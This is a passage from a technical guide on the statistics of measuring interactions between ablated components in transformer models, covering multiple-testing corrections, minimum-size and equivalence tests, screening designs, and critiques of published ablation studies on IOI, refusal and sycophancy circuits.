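Because of the shared baseline, false positives tend to occur many at a time. With no true interactions and no correction, the expected number overall is 515, whatever the correlations. But it is about 240 if the average for the intact model happens to be exactly right, and about 1,380 if that average is off by two of its own standard errors. In the second case, all the estimates shift in the same direction, so the false interactions would mostly have the same sign and could look like a general property of the model.

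Bonferroni and Holm remain valid under any dependence. They become slightly too strict, and with these correlations Bonferroni's actual family-wise error rate is about 3.5% instead of 5%. A researcher can recover most of the difference from the stored D_i without new forward passes:

1. Subtract each pair's mean from its D_i, so that every pair has an interaction of zero.
2. Resample whole prompts (or whole templates), using the same draw for all pairs.
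3. Divide each pair's new mean by its standard error and record the largest absolute value across all pairs.
4. Repeat many times and use the 95th percentile of these maxima as the threshold.

The threshold would be about 4.5 instead of 4.57, which reduces the number of prompts by less than 5%.

The Benjamini–Hochberg guarantee is less secure because its proof covers only independent tests and a certain kind of positive dependence. Positively correlated normal estimates meet this condition when the researcher tests for interactions in one direction only. The proof doesn't cover two-sided tests in general, although any excess over the target false discovery rate tends to be small. Estimates of real interactions can also be negatively correlated. Suppose head A has two backups, and B takes over on half of the prompts and C on the other half. D_i for A and B is then high on the prompts where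 D_i for A and C is low. Benjamini–Yekutieli allows for any dependence but uses a stricter threshold.

The false discovery rate is an average over repeated studies, so neither procedure guarantees that 5% of the positives in a particular study will be false. With a shared baseline, the proportion can be much higher in one study than in another.

If each condition has its own prompts, giving the baseline and single ablations ten times as many prompts as the joint ablations cuts the variance of every interaction estimate from 4v to 1.3v. This adds 12% to the total number of passes, because the baseline and single ablations make up only 145 of the 10,441 conditions. The correlations between interaction estimates fall from 0.5 and 0.25 to about 0.15 and 0.08. Pairing, which uses the same prompts in every condition, gives an even lower variance if the correlation between conditions exceeds about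 0.68.

### Zero is the wrong null hypothesis

So far, a "false positive" has meant a pair whose true interaction is exactly zero. A transformer may have hardly any such pairs. Each layer rescales the running sum of contributions to a standard size before using it, and the model rescales it once more before calculating the logits. Ablating one head changes the size of the sum, and therefore how strongly every other head's contribution counts. If two heads both affect the output, their average interaction would be exactly zero only by coincidence.

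The measurements are consistent with this. In the study by Vaidyanathan and colleagues, the intervals for all 44 IOI head pairs exclude zero. Erramilli found the same for the interaction among three groups of IOI heads, under both mean and zero ablation. *Cross-Layer Interaction under Weight-Space Ablation* (2026) measures joint ablations at two sites in different layers of a pretrained model with 1.5 billion parameters, and describes the interactions as non-negligible. But researchers had already linked all these components to the task, so the results are little evidence of how large the interactions of a randomly chosen pair would be.

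Whether effects add up also depends on the metric. *Gotta Catch them all* (2026), a study of sycophancy in language models, divides the effect of ablating a group of heads by the sum of their separate effects. For its top ten heads, the ratio is 0.963 for one type of sycophancy, which the study calls approximately additive, and 1.27 to 1.48 for two others. The effects are KL divergences, which measure how much the model's output probabilities change. For small changes, this divergence grows with the square of the change in the logits. If ablating either of two heads shifts the logits by the same small amount in the same direction, and the shifts add, then ablating both produces four times the divergence of ablating one, which gives a ratio of 2.

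If no interaction is exactly zero, whether a pair tests as significantly different from zero depends mostly on how many prompts the researcher used. An interaction of 0.005 with a standard deviation of 0.5 has about a 6% chance of being significant with 1,000 prompts and no correction. With 293,000 prompts, it has an 80% chance of passing even the Bonferroni threshold for 10,296 pairs. A correction for multiple tests can't remove such pairs from the list of significant results, because they aren't false positives.

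### Testing against a minimum size

The alternative is to choose the smallest interaction that matters, δ, and test whether the true interaction is larger than that. The null hypothesis becomes |I| ≤ δ, and the researcher rejects it if

|estimate| > δ + z × standard error

For a single test at the 5% level, z is 1.645 rather than 1.96 because, when the true interaction is at the upper boundary, +δ, only an estimate that is too high is likely to cause a mistake. Using 1.645 requires δ to be at least about one standard error. If there is too little data for that, 1.96 is the safe choice.

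The number of prompts follows from the distance between the true interaction and δ:

n = (z + z_power)² × s² / (|I| − δ)²

The table compares this test with a test against zero for all 10,296 pairs, assuming δ = 0.05, s = 0.5, 80% power and a Bonferroni correction.

| True interaction | Prompts, tested against zero | Prompts, tested against 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.06 | 2,030 | 69,300 |
| 0.10 | 730 | 2,770 |
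| 0.20 | 180 | 310 |

Testing against a minimum δ requires few extra samples when the interaction is large, but deciding whether an interaction of 0.06 exceeds a δ of 0.05 is hardly feasible. Researchers should set δ before they see the estimates, and somewhat below the interactions they hope to find.

Multiple-testing corrections are useful again when the tests use a minimum size δ, because any flagged pair with an interaction of δ or less is then a false positive. All four procedures work as before on the new p-values. Pairs with interactions far below δ have p-values close to 1, so the actual error rate is usually well under the target.

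The same data can also show that an interaction is negligible. If the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between −δ and +δ, the researcher can reject, at the 5% level, the hypothesis that the interaction is at least δ in size. The interaction of −0.004 between heads 7.3 and 2.2 passes both tests, since it is significantly different from zero and significantly smaller than 0.05 in size. A report can list pairs that pass neither test as undecided.

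Researchers can also compare interactions with each other. Erramilli calculates the difference between two group interactions: name movers with negative name movers, and name movers with their backups. The difference is 0.750 under mean ablation (95% interval 0.562 to 0.934) and 0.413 under zero ablation (0.207 to 0.611). This supports a claim about which interaction is larger, which wouldn't follow from both being significantly different from zero.

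### Screening by single effects

Running time depends mostly on the number of conditions, so most researchers test only some of the pairs. *The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* uses ten IOI heads chosen to cover five known roles, averages over 30 prompts, and reports a total running time of about 21 minutes on one CPU. Ten heads have 45 pairs, or 0.4% of the head pairs in GPT-2 small. The results can't reveal interactions with heads whose roles nobody has described yet.

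When the heads' roles are unknown, one option is to measure every head's single effect and test only pairs of the strongest heads. Testing all pairs of the top 20 takes 72 times fewer passes than testing all pairs of 144, but this screen discards backup heads such as 10.2, whose interaction with the name movers is five times as large as its single effect.

Gong and colleagues tested such a screen by ranking GPT-2 small's heads by different scores and checking how well each ranking separated the eight known backup name movers from the other candidates. Their measure, the AUC, is the probability that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen other candidate, so guessing gives 0.5. Ranking by single ablation gave 0.603, and the best score calculated from the intact model gave 0.665. Ranking by how much a head's effect grows when the three name movers are removed gave 0.941.

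This conditional screen takes two reference runs and two runs per candidate. For 141 candidates, that is 284 passes per prompt, compared with 10,441 for testing all pairs. The screen also captures interactions of every order between a candidate and the removed set, including any that appear only when all three name movers are missing.

However, researchers have to know which heads to remove. Gong and colleagues tried 16 other sets of three heads, matched to the name movers in depth, damage to the task and overall change in the output. Removing these sets recovered the backups with an AUC of only 0.40. Single ablations don't reliably identify the right set, because backups also mask the effect of removing a main head. Even with the right set, the top of the ranking contains many heads that aren't known backups (average precision 0.557), so the screen only gives candidates for testing.

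Measures that use less compute and involve no ablation can fail in a similar way. *Gotta Catch them all* reports that head 7 in layer 30 stood out when ablated, though none of six measures of attention patterns and output size had flagged it.

### Confirming on fresh prompts

A researcher can also screen pairs by measuring every interaction roughly, then measuring the strongest ones precisely. Suppose the researcher measures all 10,296 pairs on 100 prompts. With a standard deviation of 0.5, the standard error is 0.05. Even if every true interaction were zero, the top 100 pairs would all have estimates above 0.13 in absolute value. Estimates selected for being large are exaggerated, so the researcher needs new prompts to find out which of the 100 interactions are real.

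The correction has to cover only the 100 selected pairs if they are tested on fresh prompts, because those prompts were not used to select them. Bonferroni's threshold falls to 3.48 standard errors, and 1,870 prompts give 80% power for an interaction of 0.05. The first stage takes 1.04 million passes and the second at most 458,000, for a total of 1.5 million instead of 31 million.

Screening in two stages takes less computation but tends to miss weak interactions. If nearly all other pairs have interactions close to zero, a pair with a true interaction of 0.2 has a 92% chance of reaching the top 100, but a pair with 0.05 has only about a 6% chance. Even a large second stage can't detect interactions in pairs that the first stage dropped. Researchers can report the interactions that this design confirms, but they can't conclude that the other pairs have none.

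*When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* uses this approach for single effects. It selects five heads on discovery prompts and tests them on held-out prompts. Their average effect on the held-out prompts is clearly above that of both random heads and random heads from the same layers. The ranking of all 144 heads is also very stable, with a rank correlation of 0.974 between the two sets of prompts.

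Testing on fresh prompts protects only against chance. The same paper also describes the common programming error of zeroing a head's share of the attention output after the model has mixed the heads. The resulting effects had a correlation of only 0.057 with the correct ones, and the two top-five lists had no heads in common. A measurement with this error could be just as stable on new prompts as a correct one.

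### Knockoffs for interactions between input features

The most developed methods for controlling errors in a search for interactions were designed for the input features of a trained prediction model, such as a patient's age and blood pressure, rather than for components that a researcher ablates.

*Error-controlled non-additive interaction discovery in machine learning models* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) presents DIAMOND, a method that adds a dummy copy, or knockoff, of every feature. The knockoffs have the same correlations as the real features but carry no information of their own about the outcome. DIAMOND trains a model on both, scores all pairs, and uses the pairs that contain knockoffs to estimate how many real pairs have high scores by chance.

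DIAMOND estimates how many of the pairs it finds are false by counting pairs that include knockoffs. When all features are noise, mixed pairs (one real feature and one knockoff) are twice as common as real pairs (two real features), and knockoff-only pairs are as common as real pairs. The number of mixed pairs minus the number of knockoff-only pairs therefore estimates how many real pairs are false discoveries. If 50 real pairs, 12 mixed pairs and 3 knockoff-only pairs score above some cutoff, about 12 − 3 = 9 of the 50 are false, or 18%. DIAMOND uses the lowest cutoff for which this estimated share is at most the target, which was 20% in the experiments.

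This reasoning failed for existing interaction scores because they gave high values to two features that each mattered separately, even without an interaction, and knockoffs never matter separately. *DeepROCK* (Chen, Noble and Lu, 2023) describes an earlier method, from an overlapping team, that divided each pair's score by the square root of the product of its two single scores. DIAMOND instead predicts the pair scores from the single scores and keeps the remainder. Without this step, DIAMOND failed to control the false discovery rate.

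Chen and colleagues also tested p-values from a permutation procedure, corrected with either Benjamini–Hochberg or Benjamini–Yekutieli. Neither combination controlled the false discovery rate in simulations. Since Benjamini–Yekutieli is valid under any dependence among the tests, the p-values must have been wrong.

Researchers who ablate components have the advantage that they can compute an ordinary standard error for each interaction, because it is an average over prompts. Knockoffs would add little here, because a dummy head that no later component reads has an interaction of exactly zero on every prompt and so can't be used to estimate the noise in the real interactions.

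### Replication with a strength floor

Gao and Sun (2026), in *Beyond Interaction Scores*, use replication instead of knockoffs. Their method, LENS, works as follows:

1. Split the data into three parts, and train two models of the same kind on the first two.
2. For each pair of features, calculate the average prediction for a grid of values of the two features. Subtract the row and column means, so that only the interaction is left.
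3. Rank the pairs by the size of this table in the first model.
4. Use the third part of the data to measure how much of each table the second model reproduces. Keep the pair if the reproduced strength is significantly above a floor, after a Benjamini–Yekutieli correction over all pairs.

The floor is the largest of three values: a quarter of the pair's own strength in the first model, a quarter of the typical strength across all pairs, and 2% of the spread of the model's predictions. In French car insurance data, the interaction between a vehicle's age and its brand was the strongest in the first model, and the second model reproduced 78% of it. The interaction between vehicle age and region ranked fifth, but the second model reproduced only 3% of it, so LENS rejected it.

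Gao and Sun compared LENS with DIAMOND on ten benchmark functions of 30 features. Of the 104 true pairs, 64 had interactions above 2% of the function's spread. With decision trees, LENS found 91% of these and DIAMOND 45%, and LENS returned no false pairs. Their 2% cutoff favours LENS because it is also LENS's floor, but LENS still did better when all pairs above 1% were counted. It found 76% to 81% of them, depending on the type of model, and DIAMOND found 38%.

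DIAMOND kept its false discovery rate below 20% on these functions. On data with 50 features and no interactions, however, it returned at least one pair in 90% of runs with decision trees. All discoveries are false in that case, so the false discovery rate was also 90%. Most of the false pairs joined two features that each had its own effect, the kind of error the remainder step is supposed to prevent.

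LENS needs its 2% floor because an interaction strength of exactly zero is a poor null hypothesis. Two models trained in the same way share small systematic errors, which replicate almost perfectly. When Gao and Sun removed the floor and tested neural networks on data without interactions, LENS kept an average of 403 out of 1,225 pairs, with a median strength of 0.16% of the spread of predictions. By contrast, changing the significance level from 1% to 20% didn't change any of the lists for simulated data, because most pairs were many standard errors from the floor.

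LENS can miss weak interactions because each model uses only a third of the data. When features were correlated, it often reported a copy of an interacting feature alongside the real one. The extra pair replicated because both models had learned to use the copy.

For two components that are either intact or ablated, the grid in step 2 has four cells. Subtracting the row and column means leaves I/4 in each cell, with alternating signs, so LENS and ablation studies measure the same kind of interaction. A researcher could apply the LENS rule to two sets of prompts. The interaction on the second set would need to have the same sign as the first and exceed both δ and a quarter of the first estimate. If the first estimate is 0.40, a second estimate of 0.06 ± 0.03 would fail because it is below 0.10, even though it is significantly different from zero.

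Two sets of prompts can only show whether an interaction in one network holds across prompts, while LENS also tests whether a second round of training produces the same interaction. That would be much harder to test for attention heads, because there is no reason to expect head 9.9 to do the same job in two training runs.

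## Judging a reported interaction

A reader who comes across an interaction in a paper can check it with five questions:

1. Which quantity did the researchers measure? The answer covers the formula and its sign, the metric, the ablation method, the context, and whether the claim is about one prompt, one template or a whole task.
2. How many independent prompts did they use?
3. How many pairs did they examine before reporting this one, and did they select it on the same prompts?
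4. What is the confidence interval, and which sources of variation does it cover?
5. How large an interaction could the study have detected?

Answering the last question usually takes a short calculation. An interaction must be 2.80 standard errors in size to be detected with 80% power, and a 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side, so the detectable size is 1.43 times the interval's half-width. For the widest interval among the 44 IOI pairs, ±0.032, the detectable size is 0.046. If a paper reports only an estimate and a p-value, the reader can calculate the standard error from them. For example, an estimated interaction of 0.30 with p = 0.01 is 2.58 standard errors from zero, so the standard error is 0.116 and the detectable size is 0.33.

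Calculating a study's power from its reported estimate adds no information beyond the p-value. Any study that reports an estimate with p = 0.05 has a calculated power of about 50%.

### A correlation from 16 prompts

*Perturbation Probing* (Liu, Li and Wu, 2026) looks for MLP neurons that control whether a chat model refuses harmful requests. Its metric is the average logit of refusal words such as "Sorry" minus that of compliant words such as "Sure", at the first position of the answer. The method ranks neurons individually and treats their contributions as additive, which requires interactions to be small.

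To test this, they ablated pairs of highly ranked neurons from different layers on 16 prompts and added up the interactions on each prompt. They correlated these sums with each prompt's "single-neuron deficit", presumably the amount by which the single effects fall short of the joint effect. The correlation was 0.20 for Llama-3.2-3B (184 pairs) and 0.18 for Qwen3-4B (43 pairs). They conclude that pair interactions are "noisy rather than coherent".

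If each correlation is over the 16 prompts, its 95% interval runs from −0.33 to 0.63 for Llama and from −0.35 to 0.62 for Qwen, which is too wide to show that either correlation is zero or even small. With 16 prompts, a correlation has to be about 0.65 for 80% power, and detecting one of 0.20 with the same power takes about 194 prompts. The 184 pairs don't increase the sample size, because each prompt contributes only one sum.

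A correlation is also the wrong quantity for this claim. If the interactions added up to about 5 logits on every prompt, with small variations unrelated to the deficit, the correlation would be zero even though the total had the same sign every time. The average interaction and its interval would test the claim directly, but the published table has neither. "Noisy" is misleading too, because an interaction on one prompt is exact apart from rounding, so differences between prompts are real differences in the model's behavior.

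Another result in the paper suggests that the errors do accumulate. When Liu and colleagues ablated the top 50 neurons in Llama-3.2-3B, the effect was 1.11 times what they had predicted by adding the neurons' direct contributions. For the top 1,000, it was 1.37 times the prediction. Some of this excess may come from individual neurons' effects through later layers, which the prediction leaves out, but the measured effect was larger than predicted for every group size they tried.

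The choice of pairs is also unclear. The 43 Qwen pairs come from the top 20 neurons, and the strongest interactions involve five different layers. Twenty neurons spread over at least five layers form at least 70 pairs from different layers, so the 43 must be a subset, and the description of the test doesn't explain how they were chosen.

In a separate test, Liu and colleagues divided the size of each interaction by the joint effect. This ratio averaged 0.022 for Qwen3-4B, but they included only pairs in which at least one neuron had a single effect above 0.5. Two neurons that can fully replace each other have a ratio of 1, but this filter excludes them because their single effects are zero. The low average is therefore evidence of additivity in pairs with a strong neuron, but it doesn't rule out hidden backups.

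For two other models, the average ratios ranged from 0.74 to 1.48. Liu and colleagues attribute this spread to noise because the single effects averaged below 0.07. The remedy depends on the source of the noise. In bfloat16, a 16-bit number format that their method supports, consecutive values between 16 and 32 are 1/8 apart, so rounding could hide effects this small. Rerunning the test in 32-bit arithmetic would remove most of this error, but only more prompts would reduce noise from effects that vary between prompts.

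The paper also claims to have found an interaction, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. In Qwen3.5-2B, ablating one neuron made the model stop correcting a false statement on 1 of 16 prompts, and ablating another did so on 2. Ablating both did so on 5, which Liu and colleagues call superadditive. The interaction is therefore 5 − 1 − 2 = 2 prompts out of 16. Even in the most favourable case, where D_i is 1 on two prompts and 0 on the other fourteen, the mean is 0.125 with a 95% interval from −0.06 to 0.31. Liu and colleagues reran the experiment five times, but each run used 8 of the same 16 prompts, so the reruns can't show whether the result holds for new ones.

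Counting changed answers can also create an interaction where the logits have none. Suppose the right answer leads by 1.5 logits and each ablation reduces that lead by 1. Neither ablation changes the answer alone, but together they do.

### Eleven heads and four seeds

Gong and colleagues find that ablating the three name movers and eight backups together lowers the logit difference by 1.30. This is 1.9 times the sum of the heads' individual effects, which is 0.67.

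The excess of 0.63 is the sum of all 2,036 interactions of orders 2 to 11 among the eleven heads, not the interaction of any one pair. It is smaller than the interaction of +0.72 between the two groups because each group's joint effect is slightly less than the sum of its heads' single effects (0.28 compared with 0.30 for the name movers, and 0.30 compared with 0.37 for the backups).

The figures are averages over four seeds, each of which draws 96 prompts from one sentence template. The table doesn't show the spread between seeds. With four values, the t multiplier for a 95% interval is 3.18, so the interval extends 1.59 standard deviations to each side of the mean. It would reach zero only if the excess had a standard deviation of at least 0.40 between seeds. The logit difference after ablating the name movers had a standard deviation of 0.11. If the excess varies by a similar amount, its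 interval is about 0.63 ± 0.17, and the heads clearly aren't additive on this template.

The four seeds don't support a broader claim than that, because changing the seed changes the names, places and objects but not the template or the model. Treating the prompts as one sample of 384 would be just as convincing, and would lower the multiplier from 3.18 to 1.97. Gong and colleagues acknowledge that their significance tests cover only variation between prompts in a fixed model. They repeated their search for backup heads on two other templates and got similar results, but they did not repeat this comparison.

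As a control, they ablated random sets of the same size and found the effects approximately additive. This rules out the possibility that removing any eleven heads produces such an excess, for example by changing the scale of the running sum. But most heads hardly affect this task, so removing a random set may have too little effect for a departure from additivity to show. A stronger control would use eleven heads from the same late layers whose individual effects also add up to about 0.67. Gong and colleagues did match their controls for damage and depth when they tested the recovery of backups. The table gives numbers in the other rows but describes the control only as "approximately additive".

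Gong and colleagues measured the effects on newly drawn prompts, so chance in Wang and colleagues' original selection of the backups shouldn't inflate the 0.63. But researchers chose this group for its backup behaviour, so the figure doesn't show how strongly other groups of eleven interact.

### Exact values for single prompts

*Cross-Layer Interaction under Weight-Space Ablation* includes a study of the IOI task in Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. It covers five instances, each a pair of prompts with the same names in swapped roles. For each instance, the author searched all 364 heads and MLP blocks for up to six that carry the answer. In the three instances where this set contained both a head and an MLP block, the author measured the interaction between the first head and the first MLP block. The interactions were 0.124, 0.327 and 0.066 times the summed sizes of the two single effects.

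These values need no confidence interval if the claim is only about those prompts. The logits matched a reference implementation to within 0.00004, so rounding can't explain the −0.117 logits behind the smallest ratio. The author chose components arbitrarily within each circuit, so there is no reason to think the interactions were picked for being unusually large.

But one value per pair of components doesn't show how much that interaction varies between prompts. The three values aren't a sample of one quantity either, because they involve different components. In two of them the MLP block is in layer 22 or 23 and the head is in layer 25, while in the third the head is in layer 19 and the MLP block is in layer 22. Treating them as a sample would give an average of 0.17 ± 0.34, an interval that includes negative values although the ratio can't be negative. The author used the same three interactions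 to check a possible rule for predicting the sign, and commented that "three points settle nothing statistically".

One prompt is enough to show that components several layers apart in a pretrained model can interact noticeably, so their effects aren't always additive. Establishing what usually happens requires a sample. Head 9 in layer 25 appeared in all five circuits, but even if the five instances were a random sample, that result would be compatible with a true share as low as 48%. Measuring the interaction between that head and one fixed MLP block on 100 prompts from varied templates would take 400 forward passes and give a mean and a standard deviation.

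The paper also reports a much larger experiment on five small transformers trained on an artificial task. It covers 18 sets of components with 80 prompt pairs each, for 1,440 measurements. The joint effect differed from the sum of the layers' separate effects by a median of 0.59 logits. This is good evidence about those five networks, but the sample size is only five for a claim about networks trained on that task in general.

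### From "none detected" to "smaller than a stated size"

Erramilli also tested whether interactions help predict refusals in Qwen-2.5-7B. A model that added up single effects, with a small correction fitted to extra measurements, explained 98.3% of the variance on new interventions. Adding pair terms gave "no detected MAE improvement" (MAE is mean absolute error). Erramilli's rule is to add interactions only if the error on new interventions stays above the noise and the larger model reproducibly reduces it.

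That rule is sensible for choosing a predictor, but it doesn't limit how large the interactions can be. Suppose a researcher ablates random halves of 20 components, each with an average effect of 1. The unexplained 1.7% of the variance could come from 190 pair interactions of 0.085 each, or from a single interaction of 1.18, which is larger than any component's average effect.

Adding pair terms can also fail to improve predictions because the model then has more coefficients to estimate, 211 instead of 21 in the same invented example. Even if pair interactions caused half of the unexplained variance, an ordinary regression on 400 masks would predict results for new masks no better with the pair terms than without them.

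An equivalence test can support a claim that an interaction is small. It starts from the hypothesis that the interaction is at least δ in size, and asks whether the data rule this out:

1. Choose δ, the smallest interaction that matters, before seeing the results.
2. Check that the interaction is below +δ. At the 5% level, (δ − estimate) / standard error must exceed 1.645.
3. Check that it is above −δ. Here (estimate + δ) / standard error must exceed 1.645.
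4. If both checks succeed, report that the interaction is smaller than δ in size.

This is the same as requiring the 90% interval to lie between −δ and +δ. The interval is 90% instead of 95% because the true value can't be beyond both limits at once, so each check can use the full 5% error rate.

Suppose the estimate is 0.01, the standard deviation of the D_i is 0.5 and δ is 0.05. With 100 prompts, the 90% interval runs from −0.07 to 0.09, so the result is inconclusive. With 1,000 prompts, it runs from −0.02 to 0.04, and the researcher can report that the interaction is smaller than 0.05 in magnitude. An ordinary significance test would be nonsignificant in both cases.

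If the true interaction is zero, the number of prompts for an 80% chance of passing the equivalence test is

n = (1.645 + 1.282)² × s²/δ²

or 857 in this example. Detecting an interaction of 0.05 takes 785, so showing that an interaction is negligible costs only slightly more than finding one. The cost rises if the interaction is small but real. For a true value of 0.02, the test needs about 1,720 prompts.

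For a comparison like Erramilli's, the researcher would subtract the pair model's absolute error from the additive model's on each new mask. Only the upper limit matters, because the question is whether pair terms help. If the average improvement is 0.001 with a standard deviation of 0.03 over 100 masks, the one-sided 95% limit is 0.006. The researcher can then report that pair terms reduce the average error by less than 0.006. With ten masks, the limit would be 0.018.

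A small improvement in prediction doesn't imply a small interaction, as the backup interaction in Erramilli's GPT-2 experiment showed. Showing that two components hardly interact requires an equivalence test on the interaction itself.

Researchers have to set δ in advance because almost any result counts as additive if δ is large enough. Liu and colleagues split their 50 refusal neurons into two groups and found that the joint effect was within 12.6% of the sum of the groups' effects, which they take as confirming additivity. Ignoring sampling error, this result would pass if δ were 15% but fail if it were 10%.

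### What a paper should report

The most useful thing to publish is the metric for every condition on every prompt. For all pairs of 144 heads on 1,000 prompts, this is about 10 million numbers, or 42 megabytes at 32 bits each. With that file, readers can recalculate the intervals, group the prompts by template or test against a different δ. If the file isn't available, they can still recompute the power from the following:

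- the formula for the interaction, the metric, the ablation method and any other components ablated at the time
- the average metric in each of the four conditions (2^k for order k), including for control sets
- the number of prompts and templates, and whether every condition used the same prompts and donors
- the standard deviation of the D_i across prompts, and of their averages across templates
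- for any figure after a "±", whether it is a standard deviation, a standard error or half of a confidence interval
- the number of pairs measured, the rule for choosing which to report, and whether the reported estimates come from new prompts
- the smallest interaction that mattered to the researchers, and when they chose it
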